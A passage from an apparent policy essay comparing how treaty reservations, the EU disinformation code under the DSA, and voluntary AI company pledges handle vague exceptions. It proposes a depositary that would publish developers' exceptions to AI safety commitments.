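| What happens to a vague exception | The court strikes it out, and the state stays bound | Other governments object, often with little effect | An auditor can report a shortfall, and the Commission can question a weak excuse |
| What this depends on | A court that every member must accept | A depositary that circulates reservations and objections | A public list of measures, yearly audits and a law in reserve |
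| Nearest equivalent in voluntary AI pledges | None | None for exceptions, though the OECD publishes companies' answers about the G7 code | The AI Pact's list of chosen commitments, without audits |

The disinformation code relies largely on the law behind it, the DSA. A platform that drops a measure still has a legal duty to reduce the risk, and Democracy Reporting International expects it to have to show that its alternative works at least as well. Refusing to take part without explanation can count against it. The Commission has enforced the DSA, for example by fining the online marketplace AliExpress €550 million over illegal and unsafe goods. The AI Act similarly backs the EU's AI code, but no such law backs the White House or Seoul commitments as a whole.

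A depositary would be much easier to add than a court or a law, because it needs no power over the companies. It could be any office that signatories trust to receive their exceptions, publish them with a date and pass on objections. It could also return a statement like Cedar's, ask which provisions the company meant, and say publicly if the company didn't answer.

Objections might have more effect among AI developers than they did under CEDAW. Sweden lost nothing when Saudi Arabia made its exception, but a developer that pays for outside testing and delays a release loses business to a rival that does neither. The developer therefore has a commercial reason to object to the rival's exception, unless it hopes to use the same exception itself.
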